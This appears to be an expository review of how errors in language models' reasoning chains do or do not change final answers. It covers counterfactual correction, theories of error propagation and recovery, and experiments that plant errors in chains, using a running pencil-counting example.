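# Load-bearing and inert errors in language models' reasoning chains

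## What makes a reasoning error load-bearing or inert

A large language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers a question, and the text of those steps is called its reasoning chain, or chain of thought. An error in a step is load-bearing if it changes the probability of the final answer, and inert if it leaves that probability practically unchanged. An error can be inert because the model later corrects it, cancels it with another error or never uses the step.

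The distinction matters in training, where developers have to choose which steps to penalize. It also matters to anyone who reads a chain as evidence of how the model got to its answer.

### Chains, samples and rewards

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and 6 loose pencils, and it sells half of its pencils. A correct reasoning chain for finding how many remain is 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 + 6 = 102, then 102 ÷ 2 = 51.

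Each of those calculations is a step, but researchers divide chains into steps in different ways. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested how adding mistakes to chains affected the answers, treated each sentence as a step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) split chains at blank lines, so a step could be a whole paragraph. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) could split a sentence into several steps, separating, for example, a calculation from the remark after the comma that it needs checking. The number of errors counted depends on this choice. A paragraph that contains an error and its correction can pass as one sound step, even though splitting it into sentences would show both.

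At each step of sampling, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different chains. Researchers can hold the opening of a chain fixed and sample only the rest. Each complete continuation is called a rollout. If 90 of 100 rollouts from some point end in 51, the estimated probability of 51 from that point is 0.9.

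A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning chain before it answers. Most of that training is reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a fairly simple version. For each question, the company sampled 16 outputs from its model R1-Zero, rewarded those with the correct final answer and the required format, and raised the probability of outputs that scored above their group's average. The reward did not measure the quality of the reasoning, but accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

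An outcome reward is a training signal based only on the final answer, while a process reward is based on the quality of the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps of mathematical solutions, then used the labels to train a step grader, a model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. The paper calls solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning false positives, because they pass an answer check. A more specific term is flawed positive, which means a solution with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step.

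### Correcting one step

Suppose that the pencil chain goes wrong at the start: 12 × 8 = 98, then 98 + 6 = 104, then 104 ÷ 2 = 52. To find out whether the 98 is to blame, keep the question and everything before the error, change 98 to 96, and let the model write the rest many times over. Then do the same from the uncorrected 98 and compare the answers. Write q for the question, h for the steps before the error, e for the wrong step, c for its corrected version and a for some final answer. The effect of the error on a is

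P(a | q, h, e) − P(a | q, h, c)

An error is inert if, for every answer, the share of rollouts that reach it is nearly the same after the error as after the correction. If 99 of 100 rollouts reach 51 after the correction and only 20 of 100 do after the error, the error's effect on 51 is 0.20 − 0.99 = −0.79, and the error is clearly load-bearing. More formal causal scores build on comparisons like this, as does advantage, which measures how much adding a step changes the chance of an outcome.

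Testing whether an error is load-bearing requires correcting it and then rerunning the steps that follow. Suppose a chain reads 12 × 8 = 98, then 98 + 6 = 104, then 52. If only the first line is corrected to 96, a model that copies its answer from the last line will still give 52. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which deals with teams of language-model agents, keeps the steps before the error fixed, replaces the faulty action with an ideal one, and restarts the simulation from there. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) had already defined a "decisive error" as a mistake whose correction alone turns failure into success. Where several mistakes qualify, both papers pick the earliest.

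These definitions are narrower than the one needed here. They apply only to runs that failed, so they exclude mistakes in runs that reached the right answer. They also record only success or failure, whereas repeated sampling gives a probability. Finally, they assume that someone can supply the correct step. This is trivial for 12 × 8, but a faulty step in a proof may have several reasonable corrections that take the proof in different directions. The measured effect of the error could then depend on which correction the experimenter chose.

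### Ways for a wrong step to leave 51 standing

The simplest inert error is an aside. For example, a model falsely states that 12 is a prime number, then calculates 96, 102 and 51 without using that claim. Models also make unused errors on much harder problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 numbered solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no planted mistakes. One question asked for the amplitude of a wave that passes through a slab. The model described the transmitted wave wrongly, but the mistake affected the wave's phase, which the question didn't ask about.

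A model can also repair the error, as in a chain that reads 12 × 8 = 98, then "wait, that is 96", then 102 and 51. In a quantum-information problem from the same physics collection, the model first gave a rank as one, calculated several steps later that it was d, and continued with that value. A model can also make the repair without comment, writing 98 in one line and 96 + 6 = 102 in the next. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and in the next step writes x = 73, which is correct. The right value in such a chain must have come from somewhere other than the written steps. This is a question of faithfulness, meaning how far the written chain reflects the computation that produced the answer.

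Whether a repaired error counts as inert depends on when it is assessed. The error did no harm in the finished chain, but when the model wrote 98, it might still have gone on without repairing it. If the model catches the slip in 95 rollouts out of 100, the slip lowers the probability of a correct answer by about five points. If it catches the slip half the time, the error is load-bearing by the definition above, even though the model repaired it in this chain. Labeling schemes treat repaired errors differently. Yeadon and colleagues mark a false step even when the model later repairs it, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* excuses openly corrected slips, and *InT* (2026) reserves the label "critical error" for mistakes from which the model never recovers.

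Two errors can also cancel. Suppose a model writes 12 × 8 = 98, then 98 + 6 = 102, and halves that to get 51. The answer is still 51 if both calculations are corrected, so the two errors together are inert. But correcting only the addition gives 104 and then 52, so the right answer depended on the false sum. The 98 was not harmless when the model wrote it either, since most continuations would presumably have added the 6 correctly. In one of the physics solutions, the same spurious factor, which could only be 1 or −1, entered both halves of a calculation and squared to 1, so it had no effect on the result.

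Finally, the model may give a bad reason for a correct result. For example, it may write that 12 × 8 = 96 because every multiple of 12 ends in 6, although 24 does not. Later steps use the 96 but not the reason.

### Important steps and important errors

In that last case, the step containing 96 may be indispensable to the chain even though the mistake in it has no effect on the answer. Much of the literature measures the effects of steps rather than of the mistakes in them. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, count a step as causally load-bearing if replacing its content changes the final answer to the one the new content implies. If changing 96 to 90 makes the model answer 48, the step counts as load-bearing, but the test doesn't show whether the false claim that multiples of 12 end in 6 affected the answer. A decorative step, which has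 almost no measured effect on the answer, can still be correct.

Yeadon and colleagues use "load-bearing" in yet another sense, to mean a flaw in the argument for a correct answer. In one of their two cases, the model had to count the values in a certain family that lie below 14. It wrongly argued that the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The two values are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. The error makes the central argument unsound, but a correct argument would have given the same count, so the counterfactual test would probably classify the error as inert. An error can therefore be important to the logic without changing the answer, and a study that reports "load-bearing" errors may be measuring either logical importance or causal effect.

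The older terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" help make this clear. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a chain sufficient if it produces the right answer. They call a step necessary if the model no longer reaches the right answer when that step is replaced with a wrong one and the model continues from there. The chain 96, 102, 51, followed by the check 51 + 51 = 102, is sufficient, and the check is unnecessary. A chain that calculates 96, leaves out the loose pencils and halves 96 to get 48 is not sufficient, but it may still contain a necessary step.

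An error can likewise be necessary or sufficient for a wrong answer. Suppose a chain contains two independent mistakes: 12 × 8 = 98, 98 + 6 = 104, and 104 ÷ 2 = 54. The division error is not necessary for failure, since correcting it alone gives 52, which is also wrong. But a division error would have been sufficient to make the answer wrong if the rest of the chain were correct. A test that corrects one error at a time and records only whether the answer is right will therefore miss the division error, although it changed the answer from 52 to 54.

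### Sound reasoning and right answers

Sorting whole chains by their reasoning and their answers gives a table with four cells. The counts are Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid reasoning** | 96, 102, 51 (130 solutions) | No pencil example (0 solutions) |
| **Invalid reasoning** | 98, corrected to 96, then 102, 51 (24 solutions) | 98, 104, 52 (83 solutions) |

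The cell for chains with a wrong answer but no wrong step is empty almost by definition. If the last step states the answer and counts as a step, a wrong answer means at least one wrong step, unless the answer key is wrong. Of the 99 questions that the physicists reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. In translation, however, the finished text can depart from a sound plan. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, use the same four cells and call this case a "silent translation error".

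Most of the visible inert errors will be among the 24 flawed positives. In eight of these, the error was repaired or exploratory. In seven it was a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in numbers or algebra that happened to leave the requested result correct. The remaining two were the failures of argument mentioned above. The shares are unreliable as estimates because the counts are small and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases. The cases still show that each pencil variant has real counterparts in the work of strong models.

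The table does not show which errors were load-bearing, because it classifies whole chains, and a chain may contain several errors. If a solution in the bottom right cell has five false steps, only one of them may have caused the wrong answer. Even a solution in the bottom left cell can contain an error that would have led most rollouts to a wrong answer.

### The label depends on the model, the problem and the outcome

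Whether an error is load-bearing can depend on which model continues the chain. Von Recum and colleagues inserted text about a third of the way through reasoning chains, ranging from harmless paraphrase to false facts, and sampled eight continuations of each edited chain. When their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued its own edited chains, it got a majority of the eight right on 65.3% of problems. When the larger QwQ-32B continued the small model's chains, the figure was 97.1%.

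Errors are also more likely to be load-bearing on harder tasks, since a model that can work out 12 × 8 without writing anything down has little need to rely on a written result, such as a mistaken 98. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in chains that had led Gemma-2-9B to right answers. On grade-school word problems, where the model's ordinary accuracy was 86.5%, 3.9% of the continuations followed the error to a wrong answer. The figure rose to 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks, where ordinary accuracy was 57.9%. The kinds of planted error differed between the two sets, so the raw gap overstates what difficulty alone can explain, but the pattern held when Jia and Mu used identical kinds of error on the harder tasks and on a set of intermediate difficulty.

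Whether an error is load-bearing also depends on what counts as the outcome. If the shopkeeper only wants to know whether at least 50 pencils remain, 51 and 52 give the same answer, so the slip to 98 becomes inert. Errors in competition problems can be inert for the same reason. In an example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, the problem asks for m + n, and the right and wrong routes both give 29, one as 9 + 20 and the other as 7 + 22. If the problem had asked for m and n separately, the false pairing of values below 14 would have made the answer wrong.

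An error can also cause problems without changing the answer. After a planted wrong step, eight of the nine models for which von Recum and colleagues report chain lengths wrote chains about 9% to 32% longer than their originals, even though they mostly recovered. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote almost five times as much. Errors can also affect readers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out that students need correct steps, and that bad solutions with right answers are much harder to filter out than solutions with wrong answers. For example, a pupil who learns from the pencil chain that multiples of 12 end in 6 will get 12 × 7 wrong. Bao and Carpuat suggest that a visible mistake in the reasoning may make people distrust a good translation.

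One question is which errors change outcomes for a given model on a given kind of problem. Another is whether training should penalize the errors that don't. Existing rewards already treat such errors in opposite ways by default. DeepSeek-AI's outcome reward raises the probability of a whole successful output, including any false asides. The company deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. Lightman and colleagues' step grader scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so the remark that 12 is prime can lower the score of a solution ending in 51 as much as the erroneous 98 lowers the score of one ending in 52.

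## Theories of how errors propagate through a chain

The simplest theory of error propagation makes every error load-bearing. Suppose that a model goes wrong at each token with probability e, and that one wrong token is enough to spoil the answer. An output of n tokens is then right with probability

(1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 for 100 tokens and about 0.00004 for 1,000. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the formula in a 2023 talk at New York University to argue that autoregressive language models, which write each token based on the text so far, are doomed. On his slide, he stated that the formula assumed independent errors and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun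 called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The same formula also supports a more optimistic argument. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for the task length at which the chance of success falls to one half, which is ln 0.5 / ln p if the model gets each step right with probability p. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

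Nobody disputes the algebra, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the picture of the model behind it may be wrong. The formula assumes that every token carries equal weight, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs one. LeCun applied it to tokens, while most of the theories below apply to steps. Per-token and per-step error rates are not interchangeable, because a chain of 40 steps may contain 1,000 tokens.

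Dropping the assumption of independence alone can change the result a lot. Suppose a chain has ten steps and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right in 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of chains. If the errors all fall in the same 10% of chains, the other 90% contain no errors.

### Steps on a path to the answer

The assumption of equal weight is the easiest to drop. A chain can be drawn with an arrow from each step to every later step that uses it. In this model, an error can affect the answer only if a path of arrows leads from the error to the answer. In the pencil chain, the arrows run from 96 to 102 to 51. No arrow leaves the false remark that 12 is prime, so that error cannot affect the answer.

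Suppose a chain has 40 steps, 12 of them lie on a path to the answer, and each step has a 2% chance of error. The answer is right with probability 0.98^12 ≈ 0.78, but all 40 steps are right with probability only 0.98^40 ≈ 0.45. On average, 70% of the errors are inert, because the answer does not depend on 28 of the 40 steps.

Liu and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection*, derive a bound for graphs of this kind. They assume that a step is wrong if it contains a fresh error or if any step it uses is wrong. For T steps joined by E arrows, with a fresh error rate of ε and at most d arrows into any one step, their bound is

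P(final error) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T × (1 − dε)^(E − T + 1)

The second factor makes the bound much looser than necessary. Under Liu and Fang's assumptions, the answer is right exactly when no step on a path to it contains a fresh error, so extra arrows among the same steps make no difference. For 40 steps, 60 arrows and at most two arrows into each step, the bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.19, while the true rate is 0.45 even if all 40 steps lead to the answer.

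Assuming that errors always pass along the arrows is also pessimistic, since a slip may not change the answer to a question as coarse as whether at least 50 pencils remain. Whoever draws the arrows usually has only the text to go on, and the model may ignore a step that it appears to use. The arrows can also miss the effect of a check. The line 51 + 51 = 102 comes after the answer and has no arrow leading to it, but a mistake in that line could make the model abandon a correct 51.

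Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, relax equal weight at the level of tokens. They separate "key" tokens, which depend on distant text or general knowledge (facts, logical operators, references back), from the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. With k key tokens among n, their two-rate model is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

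Suppose that 90 of 1,000 tokens are key and have a 1% error rate, while the other 910 have a 0.01% error rate. The formula puts the probability of an error-free chain at 0.40 × 0.91 ≈ 0.37. LeCun's formula, with a 1% error rate for every token, gives about the same probability after only 100 tokens.

The reliability of longer outputs depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the output's length n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the probability of success declines as a power of n. If it grows like the square root of n, the decline is faster but still slower than exponential. If k stops growing, reliability could become constant, but only if the error rate on ordinary tokens keeps falling. At a constant rate of one in 10,000, the chance of getting 100,000 ordinary tokens right is about 0.00005, however few key tokens there are.

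Arbuzov and colleagues present the model as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not done any curve fitting. Nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The estimate that about 9% of tokens are key comes from counting the tokens in natural text that depend on distant context. A token in a reasoning chain can depend on distant context without affecting the answer.

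The gains from majority voting are also weaker evidence against uniformly compounding errors than Arbuzov and colleagues suggest. In majority voting, a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. In one study this raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points, and Arbuzov and colleagues argue that uniformly compounding errors could not produce such a gain. But independent errors could scatter the wrong answers over many values, and then the right answer would win the vote even if only 37% of chains reached it.

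### Recovery

Neither the graph nor the two-rate model allows the model to repair an error. To add repair, call a chain "on track" if it will reach the right answer unless something else goes wrong. Let A_t be the probability that the chain is on track after step t, c the chance that a chain on track stays there for another step, and r the chance that a chain off track recovers. A chain can be on track after the next step because it stayed there or because it came back:

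A_(t+1) = c × A_t + r × (1 − A_t)

The probability stops changing when A_(t+1) = A_t. Writing A for that value gives A = cA + r − rA, and therefore

A = r / (1 − c + r)

If a correct chain has a 98% chance of staying correct at each step (c = 0.98) and an incorrect one has a 30% chance of being repaired (r = 0.30), accuracy settles at 0.30 / 0.32 ≈ 0.94 as the chain gets longer. Without repair, the same 2% error rate leaves 45% of chains correct after 40 steps and 13% after 100.

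The recursion also shows how load-bearing an error is. If one copy of a chain is knocked off track at a step and another copy is corrected at the same step, the difference in their chances of being on track is multiplied by c − r, here 0.68, at every step that follows. An error therefore lowers accuracy by 68 percentage points one step later, 15 points after five steps and 2 points after ten. This means an early error can be inert even though the model used it at the time.

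*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived this recursion for a different process, repeated self-correction, in which a model answers a question, then receives the question and its latest answer and tries again. The researchers estimated c and r from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. When the researchers started the process at several artificial levels of accuracy, it ended at the same level each time, as the formula predicts.

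Applying the recursion to the steps of a chain is a further assumption, and Yang and colleagues state that their theory does not cover long reasoning chains. In their experiments the model saw only its latest answer, whereas in a chain it sees all the earlier text, including the errors. The recursion also gives every error the same chance of repair, although a model that has misread the question may be far less likely to recover than one that has written 98 instead of 96.

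*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which models reasoning as a similar process with a fixed error rate per step, acknowledges the problem with memory. Its mathematics requires a summary of the current state to contain everything that matters for the next step, but a language model can draw on all the preceding text. Miranda proposes testing directly whether a two-state model with recovery or (1 − e)^n better fits how success declines with length. The proposal concerns systems with a verifier, such as a proof checker that rejects invalid steps and lets the model try again, and Miranda gives no results yet. A chain without a verifier may have a much lower r, and experiments with planted errors are one way to measure it.

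### Errors that grow or shrink

So far a chain has been described as either on track or off it, but an error in a calculation also has a size. A model that writes 98 instead of 96 is off by 2. It is still off by 2 after adding the 6 loose pencils, and off by 1 after halving the total.

For a step with many inputs and outputs, these sensitivities form a matrix called the Jacobian, which records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which the step can multiply a small error. If ten steps in a row each have a norm of 0.8, at most 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11 of the original error remains. If each has a norm of 1.2, the error can grow to 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2 times its original size.

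Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, turned this idea into a bound for language models in October 2026. They compare the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) at the last step in two situations: when the model has written all the earlier steps itself, and when it has received correct ones. The main part of their bound on the difference is

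C × (ρ_1 ε_1 + ρ_2 ε_2 + … + ρ_(T−1) ε_(T−1))

Here ε_t is the largest error the model makes at step t when all earlier steps are correct, ρ_t is the factor by which that error can grow before the final step T, and C measures how sensitive the loss is to the output. To find ρ_t, one multiplies the Jacobian norms along each route from step t to the end, then adds up the products. A second term accounts for the finite size of real errors.

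That addition matters because each step a language model writes can depend on any earlier step, so norms below one do not by themselves make a chain stable. The figure of 0.11 holds only if each step depends only on the one just before it. If every step depends on all the earlier ones, each with a norm of 0.8, the sum over all routes after ten steps is 0.8 × 1.8^9 ≈ 159.

The bound can be extremely loose. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to run graph algorithms step by step and compared the bound with the measured gap in loss. For Qwen-1.5B, the bound was between six and nine times the gap. At five steps, it was about 150,000 times the gap for Gemma-2B and 2.3 million times for Llama-1B, where the bound was 4.3 million and the actual gap was 1.84. The bound is useless for predicting how much damage an error will do in those two models, but it was better for ranking. When the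 researchers trained each of them in three ways, ranking the three versions by the bound gave the same order as ranking them by the measured gap.

Their experiments also show that a model can make larger errors and still get more answers right. The researchers trained Qwen-1.5B with its weights rounded to a few values. On Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, the coarsest rounding raised the summed errors at individual steps from 1.8 to 2.9 but cut the total amplification factor from 34.4 to 9.3. Final-answer accuracy rose from 73.1% to 76.2%. On Bellman-Ford, another shortest-path algorithm, the same rounding barely reduced amplification, and accuracy fell from 75.3% to 69.6%.

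Some procedures shrink errors that no one has noticed. Li and colleagues proved that this happens when a simplified language model learns to solve regression problems by gradient descent, a method that improves a guess a little at each step. Every step pulls the guess toward the same solution, so a mistake in an early guess fades, even though nothing in the written steps would look like a correction.

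An error that shrinks is not always inert. Halving the pencil total cuts the error from 2 to 1, but 52 is still the wrong answer. Most reasoning errors are also hard to assign a size. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, use the same kind of equation to organize a survey. They call it an analytical scaffold because a state of reasoning is not generally a set of differentiable numbers. They add that a norm above one permits growth but does not guarantee it. Whether a particular error grows depends on its direction.

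### Errors that make other errors more likely

An error may also do harm without passing on a wrong value. Language models continue patterns in their context, and a context full of mistakes may be a pattern to continue. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) expresses this by adding to each step's ordinary error rate q a contribution c from every earlier error, where c now measures the influence of the context. The error rate at step t is then roughly

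q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

If q is 1% and c is 0.05, the error rate rises to 6.7% by step 40. The paper presents the formula as a qualitative approximation and does not estimate its parameters. In this model the rate rises only after a first error, so the extra errors fall in chains that already contain one, and the chance of a chain with no errors is still 0.99^40 ≈ 0.67.

Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, use a different argument to reach a much bleaker conclusion. They suppose that each written step expresses a hidden thought imperfectly, measure the information lost between the two, and call the accumulated losses "snowball errors". Using a standard inequality from information theory, they prove a lower bound on the error probability at step l. The bound rises with the average loss over the earlier steps. If the loss per step is constant, so is the average, and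 the bound alone does not show that longer chains have higher error rates. The proof also assumes that the written steps carry less and less information about the thoughts. An "error" here is a failure to reconstruct the thought from the text, so it concerns the step's faithfulness to the thought more than its truth.

Gan and colleagues then hypothesize that the chance of a correct step falls exponentially with its position, as λe^(−l), with a ceiling of 1. Multiplying over L steps gives a success probability of at most λ^L × e^(−L(L+1)/2), which falls faster than LeCun's formula. If λ is chosen so that the first five steps are certain to be right, the chance that the first eight are all right is 0.0025. As evidence, they report that for three models on grade-school problems, the estimated information per token about the correct answer fell almost exponentially as responses got longer. But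 harder problems tend to produce longer responses, so the pattern could partly reflect difficulty. Their definition of success also requires every step to be correct, so a chain with an inert error counts as a failure.

Sinha and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that errors lead to more errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. When answering without written reasoning, all but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

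Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. To separate the effect of past mistakes from that of a long context, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy consistently fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long contexts but no better with past errors.

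Thinking mode, in which the model writes a long reasoning chain before each answer, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models favor correct results over likely continuations. A simpler explanation is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new chains did not refer back to the earlier answers. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma3 models whose context contained artificial reasoning with errors. Limiting the context to the most recent turns helped Gemma3-12B. Telling models to check their previous totals had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

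These results are hard to apply to a single chain because the earlier reasoning was deleted. Within a chain, a false statement stays in the reasoning model's context until it answers. If self-conditioning operates there, an error that no step uses could still make errors in later steps more likely. The false remark that 12 is prime would then slightly raise the chance of an error in computing 96 + 6. Sinha and colleagues did not test this, since the errors in their histories were totals that the next turn needed, and the effect of one stray remark may be too small to detect.

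A follow-up experiment suggests that the harm may stay close to the original error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 records without thinking mode, keeping a running count and adding two numbers from each record. Irrelevant text before every record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, and on one machine 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. The error rate for the addition in those lines was 0.58%, compared with 0.77% when there was no irrelevant text and the count was always right. There was no sign that the wrong counts had made the model worse at adding, though the data from a second machine could not rule out an increase of up to 62% in the error rate.

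When Serval raised the count by 10 partway through, the model carried the wrong value forward in all 20 runs, as in a chain with no repair. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, the model always returned to the true count within two steps. The value of r therefore depends on the situation as much as on the model.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions models could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5, the strongest model tested at the time, completed 2,176 with thinking. If accuracy falls as (1 − e)^n, this implies an error rate of about 0.01% per addition. A model that made more errors but often corrected them could get the same score, so final-answer accuracy is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

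### Early and late errors

The theories differ most clearly over where in a chain an error does the most damage. The table applies four of the assumptions above to a chain of 40 steps. The first two rows show how much the error lowers the probability of a right answer, compared with correcting the step. The last two show the size of the error at the end of the chain, if each step depends only on the one before.

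| Assumption | Error at step 5 | Error at step 38 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair, 2% error rate | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Repair, with c = 0.98 and r = 0.30 | About 0.000001 | 0.46 |
| Each step multiplies the error by 0.8 | 0.0004 times its original size | 0.64 times |
| Each step multiplies the error by 1.2 | About 590 times | 1.4 times |

Without repair, an error at any step makes the final answer wrong. Correcting step 5 still helps less than correcting step 38, because the 35 steps after step 5 must also be right. With repair, early errors have almost no effect on the answer. In this table, early errors are more harmful than late ones only under amplification. Self-conditioning also suggests that early errors do more harm, because they can disturb more later steps.

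In a dependency graph, an error's position matters only because more later steps might rely on an early step than on a late one. An error in an unused step is harmless wherever it occurs. Under the two-rate model, early errors would do more harm if the text settles its key facts near the beginning. Gan and colleagues' theory predicts that late steps are wrong more often, but not how much each error matters.

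*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence on where errors occur in a chain. It examined chains by a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, splitting them into steps at blank lines. Errors often appeared early and then spread through steps that made sense locally. The study counted a step as invalid only if its error prevented the model from reaching the right answer, so it excluded inert errors. If every error had the same good chance of repair at each step, most fatal errors should have come near the end.

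One explanation is that r varies widely between errors. The model may soon notice an arithmetic slip, whereas a wrong approach makes all the later steps look consistent with it. Even then, the same study found that the model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the point where it had failed.

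## Planting an error and letting the model continue

Correcting a wrong step and rerunning the chain shows how much the error affected the answer. An experimenter can also do the reverse by planting an error in a finished chain, deleting everything after it and having the model write the rest. In the pencil chain, that means changing 96 to 98 and counting how many continuations still end in 51.

Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 and called it "adding mistakes". They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. A version of the model without chat training rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the chat model then finished the chain and chose an option. The researchers recorded how often it chose the same option as before, whether or not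 that option was correct.

Each task's score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the mistake. Scores ranged from 0.07 on easy school science questions to 0.52 on algebra word problems. Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam scored 0.31, and the other five tasks fell between 0.11 and 0.23. Mistakes were therefore inert in most of the easy science chains and load-bearing in about half of the algebra chains.

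Part of the explanation is that the model got 96% of the easy science questions right without writing a chain, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. But the accuracy gained from writing a chain is a poor predictor of how often mistakes in it change the answer. On the logic questions, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet planted mistakes changed nearly a third of the answers.

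The scores are approximate. Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may not have. On the other hand, the model sampled the rest of each chain afresh, so some answers would have changed even without a mistake.

The multiple-choice format also affects the count. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6%. That was not an option, so it chose 4.67%. The closest option was 7.2%, although Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of the model picking the closest one. If the model had picked 7.2%, the error would have looked inert.

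### Errors that the text can and cannot correct

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, controlled the errors more tightly. They collected correct chains for word problems from four school mathematics datasets, changed a number in each by 1, 2 or 3, and had the model continue, always taking the most probable next token. They checked by hand that carrying the altered number forward without another mistake would give a wrong answer, so a right answer meant that the model had recovered from the error.

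They planted three kinds of error in GPT-4's chains:

- A copying error changes a number that has already appeared, such as writing 13 boxes when the question says 12. The model can find the right value by looking back.
- A calculation error changes a new result, such as 12 × 8 = 98. The model has to redo the calculation.
- A propagated error changes the new result and also its next appearance, so the model continues from a text that has already used the 98.

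The table shows how often GPT-4 still got the right answer. The figures in brackets are for recoveries visible in the text, where the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or wrote the right value straight afterwards.

| Planted error | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 99% (73%) | 97% (67%) | 98% (68%) | 95% (58%) |
| Calculation | 78% (68%) | 74% (51%) | 77% (55%) | 79% (52%) |
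| Propagated | 33% (25%) | 53% (16%) | 54% (14%) | 26% (13%) |

All the original chains had ended correctly, so a 78% recovery rate means the error lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points. On GSM8K, a copying error lowered accuracy by about 5 points and a propagated error by about 74. The chance of recovery therefore varied almost fourfold for the same model and dataset, whereas it is the same for every error in the previous section's recovery theory.

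A model can also correct only part of an error. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. Yee and colleagues changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. GPT-4 calculated Daisy's total as $173, then added $100, $125 and $173 to get $398. It had corrected Samantha's total without mentioning it, but kept the wrong total for Daisy, which was based on the $123.

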